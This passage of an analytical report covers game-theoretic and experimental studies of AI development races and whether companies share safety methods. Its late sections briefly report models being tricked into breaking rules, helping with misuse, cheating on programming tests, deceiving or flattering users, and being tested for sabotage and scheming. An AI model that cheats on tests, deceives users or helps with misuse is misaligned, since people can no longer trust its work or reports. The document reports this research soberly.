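Without monitoring, conditional safety needs a much lower disaster risk than unconditional safety does. With good monitoring, unconditional safety does better, because an unsafe rival already loses out in the market. In the first row, safety spreads between 0.25 and 0.50, where the developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in a long race, but this again counts only the developers' earnings.

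Two features of the model favor conditional safety. The copying developer always sees what its rival did in the previous round, even when outsiders never find out. A company that cannot tell whether its rivals skipped their tests could not follow this strategy. The formula also does not count the risk against a developer that copies an unsafe rival, although that developer is itself unsafe in nearly every round. If the developer bore the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would spread only above 0.50 in the first row, which is still better than unconditional safety.

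According to the 2019 version, claims that artificial general intelligence is about to arrive could reduce safety, because developers that believe the race is short have no reason to adopt conditional safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a strategy that starts with UNSAFE and then copies the rival. In its short race with v = 1.5, when imitation strongly favours success, the always-unsafe strategy dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the new strategy at 60 percent and conditional safety at 90 percent. Two developers who both use the new strategy never stop being unsafe, so conduct is unsafe at 10 and 60 percent and safe at 90 percent, as the older zones predict.

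### Punishments, rewards and pledges

Rivals' reactions cannot protect safety in a short race, so later papers give safe developers stronger ways to respond. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let a developer punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, which also slows the developer itself. Punishment reduces unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone even when it greatly slows the punisher. If it slows both developers equally and is strong enough to stop the rival altogether, safe conduct spreads throughout that zone.

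If punishment slows the rival much more than the punisher, it can spread even where the risk is so low that the developers would all earn more by being unsafe. For example, if it cuts the rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race and its strategy spreads.

A developer can instead reward a safe rival by speeding it up. Safety then spreads above a risk of

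1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost by the giver) / (3v).

If the reward adds 3 to the rival's speed and subtracts 1.5 from the giver's, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. A reward that slows the giver as much as it speeds up the rival has no effect. Developers that give rewards remain rare, because an always-safe developer receives rewards without giving any. They can still displace unsafe developers, and safe ones then replace them. Rewards do no harm in the innovation zone, so Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody knows how high the risk is.

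Pledges are another way around that uncertainty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree before the race to play SAFE, where only a developer that breaks such an agreement is punished. When the risk is low, developers decline the pledge without being punished. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy is to pledge, punish those who break the pledge, and play UNSAFE against anyone who refuses it. A developer that refuses therefore gains no lead over one that follows this strategy, which is why pledges reduce unsafe conduct more than punishment alone.

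The results are similar if an institution does the punishing. But if punishment is weak, developers that sign and then cheat can enter the population. The model also assumes that a partner notices cheating by the next round.

### Developers of unequal influence

In the models so far, any developer could meet and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places up to about 1,000 developers on networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a regular grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the zones hardly change. On *scale-free* networks, where most developers have few links and a few *hubs* have very many, unsafe conduct becomes rarer in almost all short races, and the dilemma zone shrinks but does not disappear.

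Hubs take part in more races, so they earn more in total and their neighbours copy them. Hubs are probably cautious because their rivals eventually behave as they do. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 51 from each if it is safe and 31 if it is unsafe. The effect depends on hubs earning more by having more neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results return to those of the grid.

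They also make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race, a small minority of safe hubs greatly reduces unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone but does little to discourage risk-taking in the innovation zone. In a long race, one permanently safe developer among 1,000, placed at the largest hub, usually makes the whole population safe, even where the developers would earn more by taking risks. This is encouraging for rules that apply only to the largest companies. But there are so few leading AI developers that each competes with nearly all the others, so their race is closer to the model without a network.

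### Strategy and harm to others

Stafford and Trager object in a footnote that the approach does not model strategic choices. They write that it assumes natural selection can weed out unsafe developers, whereas in their own model every deployment carries some risk and failures also hurt other players.

The description of natural selection is only partly fair, because imitation weeds out the safe developers in the dilemma zone. The zones also don't depend on imitation, since a calculating developer that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe would compare the same payoffs and reach the same threshold of 0.78. Given these payoffs, a calculating developer should play SAFE at a risk of 0.7 only if it is at least 81 percent sure that its rival will, and at a risk of 0.9 only if it is at least 17 percent sure.

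Developers in these models lack foresight. Conditional developers and punishers react to what has happened, but no developer plans a secret acceleration or holds back because it expects an agreement to collapse. Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader shares knowledge because it foresees what the laggard would otherwise do, could not arise in these models. This is a serious omission for an industry with a handful of companies that employ people to think about competitors.

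Han and colleagues partly account for harm to others in an extension of the main model, where an unsafe developer's disaster also destroys a fraction of its safe rival's payoff. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because the safe rival has only 0.6 to lose. In a long race without monitoring, it makes safety harder to sustain, because the extra harm falls on safe developers and makes safety less rewarding. If the fraction is 1, the risk above which conditional safety spreads rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and the risk above which unconditional safety spreads rises from 0.64 to 0.74.

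The extension still omits the case that worries Stafford and Trager most, in which any unsafe developer can ruin everyone. If two unsafe developers could each destroy both payoffs, each would keep its earnings only with probability (1 − p)². In the short race, safety would then be better for the pair when the risk exceeds about 0.19, instead of 0.34 by the full formulas, and would spread when the risk exceeds 0.71, instead of 0.78. These figures are inferred from the model. The newest work, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), extends the race to more than two companies but still assumes that a disaster wipes out only the payoff of the company that caused it.

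Evolutionary models can represent harm shared by a whole group. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020), researchers in small groups decide whether to give up some of their payoff to follow an ethical norm. If too few follow it, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. A researcher gains from following the norm only if that one decision is likely to determine whether enough people follow it, so cooperation is easier in smaller groups.

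With LaCroix and Mohseni's payoffs, suppose that half of a group must cooperate to avoid failure, that failure takes 50 percent of everyone's resources on average, and that each of the others cooperates with a probability of one half. A member of a group of four should then cooperate if doing so takes up to 19 percent of their resources, while a member of a group of 20 should do so only if it takes up to 9 percent. The model is about following guidelines and does not include a race or a prize.

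### What a shared safety method would change

Even the evolutionary models of 2026 do not seem to let developers share safety knowledge. The closest action is rewarding a safe rival, which Han and colleagues say could represent support or "exchange of knowledge". But the reward increases the rival's speed rather than its safety, so it is more like sharing capability findings.

The models contain numbers that a shared method would change. The following results are inferred from the main model and assume that all developers have the method. The table covers methods that make care easier and assumes no monitoring.

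| Effect of the shared method | Short race: always-safe conduct spreads above a risk of | Long race: conditional safety spreads above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Halves the cost of safety (c from 1 to 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Cuts the speed advantage of unsafe conduct (v from 1.5 to 1.2) | 0.72 | 0.25 |

A cheaper safety method and a smaller speed advantage for unsafe developers both favour safety, but in different races. A cheaper method helps a lot in a long race but almost not at all in a short one, where its cost is tiny beside the prize. Reducing the speed advantage helps in a short race, but only modestly until the advantage is gone. As long as v is greater than 1, the unsafe developer finishes first and takes the whole prize, so unsafe conduct spreads at any risk up to about 0.67. If v is exactly 1, safe and unsafe developers tie, and safety spreads above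 a risk of about 0.02. The threshold drops suddenly because the model assumes that the faster developer always wins. If luck also played a part, each reduction in v would probably help.

A method that lowers the disaster risk itself instead encourages unsafe development. At a risk of 0.85, every developer acts safely and earns 51. If a shared method cuts the risk to 0.6, the race enters the dilemma zone, where unsafe conduct spreads, payoffs fall to 31 and an unsafe developer has a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the method cuts the risk to 0.2, developers earn 62 but cause disasters that did not happen when everybody acted safely. Similarly, in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, people cooperate more when cooperation requires little sacrifice and less when they think failure is unlikely. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a method that only protects careless developers may be worse to share than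 one that makes safe development cheaper or faster.

The main model can also be used to study whether a developer would share safety knowledge if it had the choice. Suppose that, in the short race with a risk of 0.6, one developer finds a safety method that also brings a large product gain, letting it work safely at speed 1.5. A rival without the method would choose to be unsafe, which earns it 31, rather than safe, which earns it 0.6. The two then tie, and the holder earns 76. If the holder discloses the method, the rival can work safely at the same speed, and the holder still ties and earns 76. The holder therefore neither gains nor loses by disclosing if a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. If the rival's disaster would also destroy half of the holder's payoff, withholding is worth only 53, so the holder should disclose.

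This assumes that the holder does not inherit the prize when its rival fails. If the holder does inherit it, withholding is worth 121 when the harm stays with the rival, and disclosure is better only if the rival's disaster would destroy at least half of what the holder has. If the rival would stay safe without the method and fall behind, withholding is worth 151. The holder therefore has most reason to help a rival that would otherwise cut corners to keep up.

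## What experiments and publication records show

In 2024 and 2025, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the evolutionary models, paid people to play the two-player race. They report the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished.

### People in the race

Each participant played a company competing with one anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe, with the same speeds and payoffs as in the main evolutionary model. A race lasted at least five rounds, and every round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Races averaged about nine and a half rounds. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, while a single round paid at most 2.4 tokens.

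At the end, a winner that had always played Unsafe lost all its earnings with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The risk was proportionately lower for a winner that had sometimes played Safe. The loser kept its small earnings regardless of how it had played.

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han pre-registered two predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted.

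The table compares the participants' choices from the second round on with the evolutionary model's predictions when players strongly imitate success.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices, model | Unsafe choices, participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The model predicts a switch to safe conduct at a maximum risk between 60 and 90 percent, but the participants did not switch at all. This reduced their earnings. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 tokens each, while someone who always chose Unsafe against a safe rival could expect about 12. Participants did choose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10 percent than at the higher risks, so risk had some effect on their choices, but the difference is barely statistically significant.

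Domingos and Han can bring the model close to these averages by making imitation very weak. At the best-fitting imitation strength, a player has a 52 percent chance of copying a strategy that earns 10 tokens more than its own, compared with 50 percent if payoffs had no effect. This fit is poor support for a theory about incentives because it depends on payoffs hardly mattering.

After the announced predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants were more likely to play Unsafe when their rival had just done so. A participant with a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after both had played Safe would have about a 65 percent chance after the rival played Unsafe. This fits the conditional strategies in the evolutionary models. The support is moderate, because in another analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout,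 the chance rises only from 50 to 57 percent and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. If a participant who was level had a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe, one who was a full step behind had about a 57 percent chance. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and only if the analysis accounts for each person's first choice. Otherwise, p is 0.113. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the same estimates associate being a step behind with slightly less Unsafe play, about 46 percent against the same 50 percent baseline.

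This is weak support for Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a laggard takes more risk than a leader. As Domingos and Han acknowledge, the design also could not show whether a player's position affects risk-taking, because that position depends on both players' earlier choices. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would solve that problem.

The experiment provides no evidence about the hazard externality, because each setback hurt only the participant who caused it. The stakes were also only a couple of pounds, and the participants were individuals with no colleagues, customers or regulators.

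### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself, and compares them with 340 of the human participants. In the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models.

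Players with similar averages can still play differently. Domingos, Han and their colleagues grouped the games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of just two patterns, and more than half of the games by GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was closest to the human one, fit none. Some of this narrowness is probably due to the set-up, since each model played a copy of itself, while people met many different rivals.

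Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk, which is closer than people came to the sharp switch in the evolutionary model. However, its overall Unsafe rate of a third suggests that it played Safe at a maximum risk of 60 percent, where the theory predicts Unsafe play. AI models that calculate may follow the theory better than people do, but one model using a simple rule is little evidence for this.

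It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the state of the race from the moves so far only 37 percent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 percent. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, its choices changed depending on which letter stood for which action. Stronger models probably do better, but the seven models in the main comparison did not take this test.

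The wording of instructions can also largely determine the result. Telling a model that its company's executive likes rather than avoids risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured taste for risk made almost no difference. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for people in this race. Researchers could use them to find confusing instructions or design errors before paying participants, but the models' rate of safe conduct is weak evidence of how people would behave, and weaker evidence of how companies would.

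### The experiment nobody has run

Neither experiment let players share a safety method. The instructions gave people only two choices, Safe and Unsafe, and *Humans Are More Diverse* lists communication and collective harm among the features its game omits.

Experimenters could test disclosure by adding a card that halves its holder's risk. At the start of each race, one randomly chosen player would receive the card and could send a copy to the rival. In half of the pairs, the card would also provide a product gain by moving its holder a quarter of a step further each round. If the condition for disclosure derived earlier is right, players should send fewer copies when the card adds speed. A setback would have to wipe out both players' earnings, since otherwise the holder would have no reason to make its rival safer. The data would also show whether rivals play Unsafe more often after receiving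 a copy, as risk compensation predicts.

### What companies publish

Companies' published research is the nearest thing to a record of what they disclose. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, and classes 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. After adjustment for shared authorship, such research made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

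The companies' safety work concentrates on alignment, which is training that makes a model behave as intended, and on testing before release. Alignment training is also the kind of safety research most likely to improve a product, and Strauss and colleagues note that it helped to make Anthropic and OpenAI prominent. If a product gain favours withholding, as predicted, little of this research should be public. Filters and content moderation are safeguards that a developer would be glad for its rivals to adopt, but only four papers in the collection deal with them.

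An older study shows the same pattern in more detail. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, then judged how far reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product would lead companies to do each kind of research.

| Kind of research | Papers | Commercial usefulness, as the authors judged it |
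|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 | Large: models become much more helpful |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) | 19 | Indirect, but possibly significant |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons for making models more capable |
| Preventing systems from seeking power | 3 | Negative: may limit what a system can do |

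The study found no papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting, or on controlling a system that its developer does not trust. It is now mostly of historical interest, since Anthropic and OpenAI were testing each other's models for sabotage and scheming by the summer of 2025. The order of the rows fits the idea that companies do more safety research when it is profitable. This is only moderate support for the prediction that they invest too little in protection against catastrophes that customers ignore, because the ratings of usefulness are the authors' own judgements.

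### Why counting papers cannot settle the question

Publication counts don't contradict the prediction about withholding, even though the most commercially useful research is also the most published, because nobody outside the companies knows how much research there was to publish. Suppose a company publishes 30 of its 100 findings that improve its product and 9 of its 10 findings that only prevent disasters. It has published more product findings, but it has withheld 70 percent of them, compared with 10 percent of the findings that only prevent disasters.

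Delaney and colleagues call the omission of unpublished work a potentially significant limitation. They point out that publishing research that makes systems both safer and more capable could help competitors, and that companies may have good reason to keep robustness research quiet because attackers could use it. The risk of helping attackers could also explain why so few papers deal with filters.

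A published paper is also weak evidence that a company wanted its rivals to be safer. Delaney and colleagues note that customers rarely notice progress in interpretability, but that it impresses technical staff, which helps with hiring. Anthropic, whose founders were especially interested in the subject, wrote most of the papers in that category. A company that publishes to recruit will choose work that looks impressive, and it can describe the result without the details a rival would need to use it.

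Even public research is hard to count. The database of Strauss and colleagues seems to miss the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. That paper had about 13,000 citations, compared with roughly 17,700 for all the OpenAI work they counted. Its method is also among the most important that any company has published for improving both safety and products. OpenAI released the paper months before ChatGPT showed how valuable the method was, so the release is weak evidence of whether a company would share a method it knew to be that valuable.

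Changes in publication over time are more informative than totals. Strauss and colleagues find signs that the number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and mention that the company may have cut back for competitive reasons. That would fit the prediction that more decisive races discourage disclosure. But the fall covers generative AI research in general, not only safety research, and Google DeepMind was also shifting its focus from research to developing the Gemini models, which would reduce publication even if the company had no wish for secrecy.

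### Ordinary and commercial reasons for silence

Accounts from people inside the companies give better evidence of motives. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than its rivals. This is the most direct evidence that competition delays publication, though it doesn't single out safety methods. In Gan's scenario, a six-month delay would last a third of the most dangerous period.

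The LessWrong essay on closed-door safety research separates commercial reasons for not publishing from ordinary ones. Commercial reasons include protecting a company's image, avoiding trouble with regulators and saving a result for marketing. The ordinary reasons are that writing a paper takes time and many results are small improvements that hardly deserve one. According to the essay, ordinary reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety work.

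The essay draws on private conversations with staff, whose accounts differ by company. A former policy researcher at OpenAI described growing obstacles to publication, especially for papers that raised a problem without a solution. A senior employee at Anthropic said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. There were only a few of these conversations, and current employees have some reason to present their employer well.

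If companies leave safety results unpublished mainly for ordinary reasons, those results should mostly be minor or tedious to write up, and models of disclosure have little to explain. If the reasons are mainly commercial, the unpublished results should include valuable methods that also improve the product. Outsiders cannot check which is true because they do not have a list of what a company knows.

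A lack of publications is hard to interpret for two further reasons. The first is antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that the possibility of legal action may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if the fear is unfounded, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what they allow. A developer could therefore withhold a method even when it would gain by sharing it. The second is that companies can share without publishing. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange safety information, but few details are public. If members exchange methods through it, they disclose them in the sense that matters for a race, but a count of papers would miss those disclosures.

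### Sharing tests

The best-documented case of direct cooperation involved testing rather than sharing methods. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its own models to allow the tests.

OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were very good at protecting hidden instructions but easier to trick into breaking their rules than OpenAI's own reasoning models. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, o3 did best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

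Each company gained something it could not easily have produced alone. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests mostly matched its own priorities but included unfamiliar scenarios, such as whistleblowing. The case therefore supports two earlier predictions, that competitors exchange knowledge when each has something to offer and that near-equals are the most likely partners. The support is limited because this was a single pilot in which the companies shared little. Neither handed over a training method, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, so the weaknesses Anthropic found were in older models. In its report, OpenAI partly credited its safe-completion training for GPT-5's improvements.

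Public comparisons like this one also let customers see whose model is safer. This could make developers less willing to share methods, as could outside testing of rare failures.

### Releases and secrets in 2026

Companies now release much of their safety research outside formal papers, which makes paper counts even less useful. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour. By the reasoning from Gan's model, sharing a tool that speeds up safety research restrains a race more than sharing a finished safeguard. OpenAI presents LASER, a technique for picking out the data most worth examining in safety tests, on its *Alignment Research Blog*, whose contents it describes as informal updates.

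Some of the releases are methods. Anthropic's blog describes one that stops a model from learning to cheat on programming tests by openly asking for cheating in the training prompts. Customers who use models to write code would value this, so its release is a small counterexample to the prediction that developers keep such methods secret. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise the training methods. The best methods greatly reduced the problem across ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of the user, while largely preserving the model's general ability. Developers have little product gain to protect in a method that leaves ability unchanged, so the theory predicts that they will publish it. But the three did the work in a fellowship programme, and fellows have their own reasons to publish.

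The clearest evidence of secrecy in 2026 is about capabilities. Brinton used a METR chart in *If it's not safe for the public* to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control over it is widening dangerously fast.

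These reports are relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that a safe pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. They show that firms can hide it, since rivals cannot see the strongest systems, but not that hidden progress has made anyone race faster. They do not directly address safety methods, though a developer that trains an unreleased model with a new method can keep both secret.
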